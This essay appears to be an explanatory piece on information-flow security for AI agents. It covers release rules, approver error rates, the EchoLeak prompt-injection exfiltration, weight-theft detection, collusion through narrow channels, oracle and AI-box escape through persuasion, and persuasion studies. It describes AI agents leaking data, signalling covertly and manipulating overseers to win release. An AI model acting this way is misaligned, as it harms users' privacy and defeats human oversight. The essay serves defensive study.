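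Delimited release compares only how much information gets out, so it allows some releases that nobody would want. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that if a policy permits publishing an encrypted secret, and each secret has a different encrypted form, the definition also permits publishing the secret itself. Either one is enough, in principle, to identify the secret, and the definition does not account for the difficulty of decryption that makes encryption useful.

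### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to deal with attackers who influence a release. It requires that an attacker be unable to affect what information a system releases, or whether it releases any. Myers and colleagues illustrate it with a short program, in which z is secret and y is public:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change x decides whether the release happens. If he can get another secret into z, he decides what the program releases. If he can do neither, the release is robust.

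In symbols, let a and a′ be any two texts the attacker might write, let s and s′ be any two secrets, and let O(a, s) be what he observes. The release is robust if

O(a, s) = O(a, s′) implies O(a′, s) = O(a′, s′).

If one text does not let an attacker tell two secrets apart, no other text does either. An attacker who interferes therefore learns no more than one who only watches.

Suppose Nora has a private file listing her selling prices and what each product costs her. She tells the assistant to read a stranger's enquiry, summarise the file and send him the summary, which she expects to give him the selling prices. Two versions of this file could have the same prices but different costs. If the stranger asks for a price list, he gets the same summary from both versions. If he asks how the prices compare with the costs, the assistant may mention the costs, and the summaries would differ. He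 can therefore learn more by wording his email differently, so the release is not robust. This can happen even if his email contains no command and he means no harm.

The assistant could instead write the summary in a separate model call that never receives the enquiry. Every version of the email would then get the same summary, which makes the release robust, but the summary might not answer the stranger's question.

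This arrangement stops being robust if Nora tells the assistant to answer every price enquiry, because a stranger can then trigger a release by asking for a price. To allow such cases, Myers and colleagues define a weaker property, qualified robustness, which permits endorsement. Nora's system could endorse only the fact that the email is a price enquiry, and let only that fact trigger the reply. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) explains that enforcing the strict property means prohibiting endorsement, since endorsed data may influence later releases.

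Robustness also doesn't show that a release is wise. An assistant that sent Nora's costs to everyone, whatever they wrote, would pass the test because no email could make it reveal more than any other would. Nora would still need a policy on what the summary may contain.

A type checker can enforce robustness by requiring that both the released data and the conditions that lead to its release be trusted. FIDES's trusted-action policy enforces only part of this, because it lets a trusted decision send out untrusted data.

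### Four release rules for agents

Designers of agents mostly choose among four kinds of release rule, or combine them:

| Release rule | What it checks | What it assumes | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of recipients | The address | Everyone on the list may read whatever the agent sends, and each address leads only to them | A guarantee about the address, but not the content |
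| Yes or no, or a short menu | The form of the answer | No choice on the menu is harmful, and something limits the number of answers | A guarantee about how much each answer can carry |
| A second model as judge | The meaning of the message or action | The judge knows the policy and resists manipulation | A probability |
| A person's approval | Whatever the person notices | The person reads the request and understands its effects | A probability |

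A recipient list is easy to enforce but, like a sandbox's allow-list, can permit more than its author intended. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, was allowed to contact Anthropic's service because it could not run otherwise. An outside report showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The address check worked correctly, but it let the upload through because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants every function available there, and it now rejects requests that don't carry the session's credentials.

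*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents securely, combines a list of trusted recipients with single-use permissions. Each permission covers one exact text, one sender and one destination. If Nora approved a paragraph for the bank, the assistant could not use that permission to send a different paragraph or to send the same one twice. The design does not control what the bank does with the paragraph.

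For short answers, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a small piece of trusted code to decide what may be released. The model may propose a value, such as a file path or a time interval. The code converts it to a standard form, checks it against trusted records, and releases it only for use in a particular field. A long explanation in ordinary prose can't be released this way. The method would suit Tom's delivery date, which code can compare with the order record.

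Many short answers can together reveal a secret, as Lampson's bills can. The lecture slides describe an electronic wallet that reveals only whether its balance is at least a given amount. A program that asks about one amount after another can work out the whole balance, one bit at a time. The rule should therefore not let a stranger choose the questions.

A second model can judge prose better than simple code, which cannot judge it at all. Designers restrict what this model reads to make it harder to manipulate. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides whether the agent's riskier actions may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Including them made the model worse at recognising actions the user had not authorised.

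This design applies part of the idea behind robust declassification, since a stranger's email never reaches the approver directly. But the email can still influence the agent that writes the tool call the approver judges. *Agent libOS* gives model judges less authority. They can veto a release or refer it to someone else, but not authorise one, so a judge's mistake can't release anything by itself.

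### How often people approve

User approval has an advantage over the other rules because the user knows what she meant by her request. But it only helps if she reads each approval prompt, and the published figures suggest that many people don't.

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" stop paying attention. At the time, Claude Code asked by default before changing files or running most commands. Anthropic later reported that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. A high rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to refuse when they had a whole plan to consider.

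Many users avoided some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also commissioned a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks, and partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Low stakes less easily explain the decline, since they stayed the same throughout the session. Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default.

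Sandboxing reduces the number of decisions people have to make. When Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox, with no network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. This reduction doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, because the operating system enforces the limits. The drop doesn't show that users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Automatic approvers

Anthropic and OpenAI both now have a model make many of these decisions instead of a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. A separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this changes only the reviewer, and the sandbox keeps the same limits on files and network access.

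The most detailed independent test is by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files, and recorded every action that reached each product's approver. An action counted as out of scope if it affected anything the benchmark's answer key did not allow the agent to change.

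| Approver and source | Actions that it should have blocked | Wrongly approved | Harmless actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | 1,053 dangerous commands | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | The same 1,053 commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Claude Code, earlier version (Anthropic) | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, earlier version (Anthropic) | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | 0.4% |
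| Claude Code (Yang and colleagues) | 24 out-of-scope actions | 54% | 37% |
| Codex (Yang and colleagues) | 84 out-of-scope actions | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code (Yang and colleagues) | 35 out-of-scope actions | 80% | 31% |

Most of these tests cover damaging actions, such as deletions, as well as disclosures. The 5.7% figure comes closest to an error rate for releasing secrets. The 17% figure rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

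Anthropic strengthened Claude Code's approver after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked it with artificial cases. The approver's miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, then tested several agents with prompt injections at Anthropic's request. With Codex's Auto-review, 5.83% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access without review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test is weak evidence of how well Claude Code's approver works.

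Yang and colleagues found much higher miss rates, mostly because of missing information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a certain range without saying whose. The answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the approver agreed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the user's request or in anything the tools had returned.

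Using a stronger model as the approver did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage of checking and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tests, the same setup blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions, up from 23.

Stating the limits helped much more. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying which files or services the agent could change, and had the approvers judge the same actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the answer key, so these results show what approvers can do when somebody has already worked out the right rule.

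*SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark of models acting as gatekeepers, found the opposite problem. The models wrongly refused authorised work 471 times and allowed unsafe work only 15 times. They did worst on requests that raised a real risk the evidence had already ruled out. The two results are compatible if models tend to refuse actions that look dangerous and allow those that look routine. Deleting an old file looks routine to an approver that doesn't know who owns it.

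### Is the system only as secure as its release rule?

Labels, fixed plans and sandboxes confine private data, and a release rule allows some of it to leave. An attacker who can get the rule to approve the wrong message doesn't have to defeat the other defences. On this argument, replacing the release rule with a fallible judge makes the whole system's guarantee only probabilistic, however rigorous the other parts are.

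Repeated attempts make a small error rate more serious. Claude Code returns control to the user after three blocks in a row. If each attempt to send data out had an independent 5.7% chance of approval, about 16% of attackers would succeed within three attempts. Real attempts are probably not independent, since an approver that blocks one message is likely to block a similar one.

The argument applies only to data that can reach the release point. If the model that writes to the bank has received only the accountant's note, its message cannot reveal the payroll, even if the approver is careless. The other defences therefore still determine how much data a mistake can expose.

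Defenders of explicit release points reply that people can inspect a small piece of code far more thoroughly than a whole agent. The lecture slides give an example from ordinary software, a program Askarov and Sabelfeld wrote for playing cards over a network without a trusted dealer. It had about 4,500 lines, in a language that checks information flow, and they could list all 14 of its release points, with what each released, on whose authority and at what stage of the game. A reviewer can question each of these deliberate releases. The checker must also cover the remaining lines because they determine what reaches the release points, as the average-salary program shows.

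This reply is strongest when the release rule is ordinary code. A model that judges messages is as hard to inspect as the agent it supervises, but it is easier to test because its role is narrow. For example, Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same 227 recorded actions and compared their verdicts. That comparison would be much harder with agents that each choose their own actions.

Inspection can also confirm that a rule works as written without showing that it is the rule the user wanted. Nora could authorise one message to the bank, sent to a single address and stating the month when the cash will run out. Code could check the address and the month and ensure that the message is sent only once. If the bank wants a prose explanation, those checks no longer cover everything the message may reveal. Nora would have to read it carefully herself or rely on a judge that sometimes makes mistakes.

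## How much a permitted output can reveal, and to whom

A summary that only Nora sees reveals nothing to outsiders, however much private data it contains. But the chat or mail program she reads it in may contact other computers while displaying it. If the summary includes an image from a stranger's website, the program may request the image from that site, and the site's owner then learns of the request even if Nora never clicks on anything.

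### What the display software sends

When software requests a page or an image, the site receives the exact address requested and commonly logs it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that an address can contain private data as well as a destination, so a misled model can disclose the data just by requesting that address. The user may not notice, because software often loads images and link previews in the background.

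EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker steal data without the victim clicking anything. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack started with an email that the victim didn't need to open. When the victim later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot could send information from the victim's earlier chats to the attacker's server. Aim Security, the firm that reported the flaw, found that the attack got past a filter for prompt injections and several protections on images and links. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers.

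Microsoft (2025) lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences, alongside data governance and user consent. A deterministic block works even when an attacker has completely misled the model, but it covers only the methods Microsoft knows about.

A security researcher had already reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Microsoft changed Bing Chat in May 2023 so that it generally could not load outside images. OpenAI added a first check on web addresses in December 2023, left it out of some of its apps, and strengthened it around August 2025.

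In its current check, which OpenAI explained in January 2026, ChatGPT looks for the exact address in an index of public pages. OpenAI builds the index by scanning the web, without access to anyone's conversations. The agent may load an address automatically if it is in the index. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites because many legitimate sites forward visitors to other sites. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

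OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard for requests that would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Showing the information gives the user more to judge by than an ordinary permission prompt does, but she still has to read it.

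An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain Nora's data. But the agent's choice of address can still depend on her data. For example, it might visit a page about emergency loans only if cash is short. The check therefore stops explicit flows but leaves some implicit ones. Embrace The Red calls it a significant improvement but warns that small amounts of information can still get out. OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak the user's data through the address itself.

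A stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, became available to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests to prevent the last stage of a leak. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed it and quoted OpenAI's warning that hostile text can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate.

### Measuring a leak by the chance of guessing

If small leaks will remain, someone has to decide which matter. Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program's output reveals about a secret. Noninterference is the case where the output reveals nothing about it.

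Smith proposed the measure that many analysts now use in a 2009 paper, which Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces in part. It compares an adversary's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after he sees the output. Let s be a possible secret and o a possible output:

V = the largest Pr[s] over all secrets

V′ = the sum, over all outputs o, of the largest Pr[s and o]

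leak = log2(V′ / V) bits

V is the adversary's chance of guessing the secret if he picks the most likely one. V′ is his average chance if he sees the output first and then picks the one that is most likely given that output.

The probability of s and o together can't exceed the probability of s alone, so each term in V′ is at most V. A program with N possible outputs can therefore multiply the adversary's chance by at most N. If the program uses no randomness and all secrets are equally likely, it multiplies the chance by exactly N, and the leak is log2(N) bits, which is the capacity formula used for the bill.

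Suppose a program answers one yes-or-no question about a four-digit PIN, and all 10,000 codes are equally likely. The program has two possible outputs, so the chance of guessing the PIN rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a leak of 1 bit.

The choice of question makes no difference to this figure. If the adversary asks whether the PIN is below 5,000, either answer leaves 5,000 codes, so his chance of guessing it is 1 in 5,000, or 2 in 10,000. If he asks whether the PIN is 1234, the answer is almost always no, which barely helps him. But once in 10,000 times the answer is yes and he knows the code, so his average chance is still 2 in 10,000. The choice does matter if he can ask several questions. By halving the remaining codes each time, he can find any PIN in 14 questions, whereas trying one code at a time could take thousands.

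Smith showed that measuring leaks by average uncertainty, the quantity H in the formula for covert channels, can rank programs in the wrong order. Many analysts had used this measure. In one version of his example, the secret is a random 16-bit number. One program publishes the whole number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise publishes 1. Another always publishes the number's last three binary digits.

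Measured by average uncertainty, the program that sometimes publishes the whole number leaks about 2.2 bits, and the other program leaks 3. But the first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 8,192 possibilities. Smith's measure reflects this danger much better, with leaks of about 13 bits for the first program and 3 bits for the second.

The same calculation applies to totals and averages. Suppose six people each vote for one of two candidates at random, and an official publishes the tally. The tally has seven possible values, so it raises the chance of guessing everyone's vote from 1 in 64 to 7 in 64. A larger electorate makes such a guess much harder, although a unanimous result reveals every vote however many people voted.

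Smith did not think a single leakage figure could represent every threat. A program that publishes the whole 16-bit number one time in eight leaks 13 bits, and so does one that always publishes all but the last three binary digits. An adversary with several guesses would prefer the second program, because it leaves only eight possibilities. If a wrong guess set off an alarm, he might prefer the first, because he would know when he had the number.

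### A diagnosis worth 0.08 bits

Now suppose the secret is whether a patient has an illness that affects 1% of people, and a program gives a correct yes or no. The answer reveals the secret completely, yet the secret contains very little information by the usual formula:

H = 0.01 × log2(1 / 0.01) + 0.99 × log2(1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits.

Smith's measure gives an even lower figure. An adversary who guesses "healthy" without seeing the answer is already right 99% of the time, and the answer raises this only to 100%.

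| | Four-digit PIN | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty beforehand | 13.3 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Chance of guessing correctly without the answer | 0.01% | 99% |
| Chance of guessing correctly with a one-bit answer | 0.02% | 100% |
| Leak by Smith's measure | 1 bit | 0.014 bits |

The diagnosis scores as the smaller leak on both measures because they average over all patients, most of whom are healthy. But when a patient is ill, the adversary's estimate of the probability that she has the illness rises from 1% to 100%. A limit of one bit per answer therefore protects the PIN fairly well but does not protect the diagnosis. One bit is also enough to reveal whether Nora's firm is short of cash.

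Later researchers generalised Smith's measure to allow for such differences. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes g-leakage, in which the analyst specifies how much the adversary gains from each guess about each possible secret. Smith's measure is the special case where the adversary gains one point for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.

A leak can be scored in money. Suppose 1% of applicants for insurance are ill, and the insurer would save 10,000 dollars by rejecting an ill applicant but lose 200 dollars of profit by rejecting a healthy one. Without the diagnoses, the insurer accepts everyone, because rejecting everyone would bring in 0.01 × 10,000 − 0.99 × 200 = −98 dollars per applicant. With the diagnoses, it can reject only the ill and gain an average of 100 dollars per applicant. That average is small, even though every ill applicant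 loses their cover.

### The strategic confinement argument

Schroeder de Witt builds a more general argument on secrets like this. He accepts that Lampson's fallback, a limit on a channel's capacity, restricts how much information gets out, but denies that it necessarily restricts the harm. His argument runs as follows:

1. A permitted output keeps some capacity to carry secret information.
2. A capable sender can work out which fact would do the most damage.
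3. The sender and the receiver share enough background knowledge to settle on the same fact without discussing it.
4. The output therefore needs to carry only the value of that fact, which may take a single bit, so a small leak can do great harm.

To support the claim about capacity, he changes Lampson's example so that the customer can no longer calculate the bill herself and can check only that it looks roughly plausible. Her one remaining guarantee is that the bills can leak no more than the capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills. He thinks systems of AI agents are generally in this position, because nobody can write a complete specification of a trained model and certify that the model follows it. Ordinary text can also carry content hidden from its readers.

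Agents differ from older software as senders because an agent that understands a customer's record could choose to leak the part that matters most, such as her credit score. A conventional billing program might also leak part of the record, but it would not select that part for its importance.

The claim about shared knowledge draws on game theory. People who can't confer often coordinate by picking the option that stands out to all of them. Similarly, if another agent sends a lender's agent one bit about a loan applicant, both agents may assume it indicates whether she is likely to default, without using any capacity to agree on what it means.

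One objection is that this is merely compression, with shared knowledge serving as a codebook. Schroeder de Witt agrees in one sense, since the classical theory has always allowed for any code. But he is concerned that the agents can choose what the compression preserves according to how much harm it will do.

He concludes that a limit on capacity supports a claim about harm only if the defender can also establish at least one of three things:

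- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the uncertainty of the most harmful fact available to them.

The capacity condition is often easy to meet when the harm is spread over a long record, but very hard to meet for the diagnosis, where total capacity would have to be less than 0.08 bits.

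Even meeting the condition as stated may not be enough. A ten-bit bill meets it, because its capacity is less than the 13.3 bits of uncertainty in a PIN. But the bill has 1,024 possible values, and by Smith's measure it could raise the chance of guessing the PIN from 0.01% to about 10%. Elsewhere in his note, Schroeder de Witt uses a stricter and safer standard, under which the output must carry "almost no information" about the harmful fact.

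### Does it apply to an ordinary assistant?

The claim that some capacity remains is the easiest to accept, because even an answer such as Tom's delivery date, which need not depend on a secret, can be worded in many ways.

Nora's assistant has no evident reason to harm her, but an attacker's instructions can make it a strategic sender. Aim Security said that EchoLeak made the model act against its user by having it pick out the most sensitive data in its context. A model that can judge sensitivity and follows the wrong instructions can select the most damaging fact without having harmful aims of its own.

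The argument is weaker when it comes to the receiver, who must see the output, suspect that it contains a signal, and interpret it as the sender intended. Tom sees the assistant's reply, but he isn't looking for a signal and has no reason to connect "It arrives on Tuesday" with the firm's cash. The stranger is a more likely receiver, because he can say in his email what he wants to know. They then need no shared background, but the stranger must still get a reply or see some other effect of the assistant's actions.

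Other agents may be the most likely receivers of a signal. Agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests shared information, but in readable messages, so the incident does not show that agents can agree on a signal's meaning without discussing it.

Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games and others in which models learned simple forms of hidden communication. He reports no experiment that tests his premises together, with an agent choosing the most damaging fact and conveying it through a narrow channel to a receiver who understands it. He also cites preliminary work suggesting that agents coordinate more reliably when they interact repeatedly or share files and common knowledge. Operators can restrict shared files and repeated contact, but he sees no established way to control what agents know in common.

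A leak can also do harm without this coordination. When Assistant B asks Tom to pay early, Tom may guess that the firm is short of money, even though nobody chose to reveal that or agreed on a code. The strategic argument matters most where a defender has accepted a narrow channel, believing that little harm can pass through it.

It is less clear how much the argument adds to earlier measures of leakage. Smith's limit already covers a strategic sender, because a program with N possible outputs can multiply the chance of guessing the secret by at most N, however it chooses among them. g-leakage accounts for the difference between trivial and damaging facts. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this work, along with research that treats leakage as a game between attacker and defender. He claims his argument differs because the analyst in those frameworks fixes the adversary's gains in advance, whereas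 capable agents can search the data and find a damaging fact that the analyst did not think of.

The mathematics already existed, and the new part is a warning that a designer who scores only the leaks she has listed may miss the one that matters. If an agent can send one bit to someone who will understand it, the cautious assumption is that the agent can use that bit to answer any one yes-or-no question about everything it has read.

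Schroeder de Witt predicts that better models will help agents more than they help the monitors watching them. In his view, better monitoring mainly reduces the number of bits that get out, while better agents can do more harm with each bit. He offers no measurements of either effect. He suggests relying more on incentives, and designing systems so that whatever still leaks cannot do unacceptable harm.

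His condition on capacity refers to the most harmful fact *available* to the agents, so it also suggests a more familiar remedy, which is to limit what they are given. An agent cannot choose to reveal a fact it has never received, so a separate call that receives only Tom's question and the delivery record cannot reveal the cash shortage, however long its reply. For a secret as small as the diagnosis, controlling what the model reads is much more effective than restricting how much it can write.

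### Where limits on volume work

Limits on output volume work best when a secret is very large and a thief needs nearly all of it. One example is an AI model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Someone who stole them could run the model on their own computers without the developer's safeguards. For the same reason, the 1985 limits on covert channels protected a large file far better than a cryptographic key.

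Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes controls on the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold the model weights. Security systems detect unusual outgoing traffic and can block it. The company eventually aims to set the limits so low that it would very probably detect a theft before it was complete, even if the thief had already broken into much of its network.

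Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025, full report) calls these controls preliminary and experimental, and gives no figure for the limits. It says that building them had an unexpected benefit, because the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It also says that Anthropic may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. The security standard did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who target the company specifically.

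Servers that answer users have to send out a lot of text, so a limit on their total traffic can't be very low. An attacker who controlled such a server could try to smuggle the model's weights out in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed checking that the answers match what the model should have produced.

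The check relies on how a model picks its words. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software chooses one using pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, input and seed can repeat the calculation and should get almost exactly the same text. The match isn't perfect because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order.

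In the proposed system, the service logs each input, output and seed. A separate, trusted server repeats a random sample of the calculations and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have produced with that seed. To avoid detection, an attacker has to keep any changes to the output within the small differences that honest servers also produce.

With Qwen3-30B-A3B, this left an attacker able to send less than 0.5% of the information he could otherwise have sent, which would slow him down by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy service would take over 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the delay gives a security team time to respond, and that the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

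These figures assume that the checking server is honest, nobody can alter the logs, and the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check and has no other way to get data out, such as a timing channel. The remaining 0.5% is still a lot of data. A terabyte over 200 days is 5 gigabytes a day, enough for a very large number of passwords and private emails.

Rinberg and colleagues did not specify how an operator should combine flags on individual tokens. A follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), found that flagging individual tokens is a poor basis for an alarm. An alarm triggered by the first token rated dangerous went off in at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 answers and missed every sequence from one kind of attack.

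A new monitor that adds up evidence over many answers did much better. In the tests, it raised no false alarms and detected that same attack every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. But it often missed a better-informed attacker who sent less information. On one of the four models, it detected none of the sequences that leaked 0.03 bits per token.

At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take roughly 270 trillion tokens, a 256-bit key about 8,500, and a yes-or-no fact about 33. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that rates this low may slow weight theft enough to matter but do not protect small secrets. They add that verification can never close the channel, because a server has to produce answers.

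Verification would not have stopped the stranger from misleading Nora's assistant either. It confirms that the right model produced the text from the recorded input, which includes his email. If the email led the model to mention the cash shortage to Tom, the trusted server would repeat the calculation, get the same reply and find no mismatch.

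## What an output can do through the person who reads it

Suppose Nora moves her assistant to a computer with no network connection and copies her inbox onto it. Only she can see the summary it writes, so nothing leaks, and the assistant can't send, pay or delete anything. But the summary describes the stranger as an established supplier with a good offer, so Nora goes to another computer and pays him a deposit. The assistant never had access to her bank account, but its summary led her to make the payment.

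Isolating the computer could not prevent this, because Nora herself carried the effect outside it. Secrecy rules don't address it either, since they limit what outsiders can learn and no outsider learned anything. The problem is influence, which is a matter of integrity. An integrity label would mark the summary as untrusted, but the guarantees of FIDES and CaMeL don't cover attacks that only change the text Nora reads. A label also records whose text went into an answer, not whether the model handled it well. A model could give Nora bad advice even if she trusted the sender of every email.

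A rule against all influence would be useless, because an answer that couldn't change what Nora believes or does would not be worth reading. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, therefore separates rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons the reader can examine, from manipulation, which gets around her ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The same sentence can be either, depending on what is true and what the reader already believes, so a program that checks addresses and labels cannot tell them apart.

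### Oracles and boxes

An oracle is an AI system limited to answering questions. The idea appealed to people worried about very capable AI because an oracle would be useful without having any direct means of acting. Isolating a system in this way is often called boxing. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways to control an oracle and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, set out the main difficulty, which runs as follows:

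1. Suppose the box is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers.
2. People act on the answers, so the oracle's choice of answer still affects the world.
3. An oracle with goals that more control would serve has a reason to choose answers that lead people to give it more control.
4. A sufficiently skilled oracle could find such answers, perhaps by feigning goodwill, offering bribes, making threats, or changing events in ways that eventually lead to its release.

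A perfect box is therefore not enough if the oracle has goals of its own and is very good at influencing people. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume both on purpose, because a design that is safe under the worst assumptions is also safe under milder ones. Nora's assistant could mislead her without having goals of its own, since it can get them from the stranger's email or the company that runs the model. We need experiments to find out how good a model is at changing people's minds.

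In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) thought that long-term, secure confinement of a superintelligence was unlikely, but proposed a protocol that might delay the harm while people benefited from the superintelligence's answers. People would ask it only "safe questions", which a person could eventually answer without help. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that look equally promising, and each would take three years to test. The AI uses a single bit to tell her which to test first. If it chooses badly, she loses three years, which could also have happened if she had chosen at random.

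The protocol limits the harm from one answer by excluding most of the questions people would want a superintelligence to answer. It also depends on the operators following it. After a run of good answers, they may want longer ones, and a rule about which questions are safe does not stop them from changing it.

### The AI-box games

For many years, the best-known evidence that an AI could persuade a person to release it came from two role-plays in 2002. In each, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in a private text chat with a gatekeeper who could release it and had said he couldn't imagine being persuaded to. They had to talk for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let the AI out, even though Yudkowsky would have paid $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if they had kept it in.

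The players agreed to reveal nothing but the outcome, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work on other people. The gatekeepers had little to lose, and Yudkowsky played the AI both times. He later played three more games for larger sums and lost two of them. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do show that two people who were certain they wouldn't let the AI out did so anyway.

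The rules he wrote after the second game also leave out the more ordinary danger. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release it, so it has still not won if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape. But people consult an oracle to use its answers, and they can do that without deciding to release the AI.

### How far a conversation changes minds

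*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

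Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group did. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, and 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people best when instructed to provide facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the models were often less accurate when they were more persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making more claims.

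*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders. The persuaders in every group below except the first competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
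| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. Its advantage came from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

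Limiting output volume therefore reduces an AI's influence on readers, although it does little to stop a small secret from leaking. But the limits only brought the AI's influence down to the level of skilled people, who moved participants nearly ten points.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

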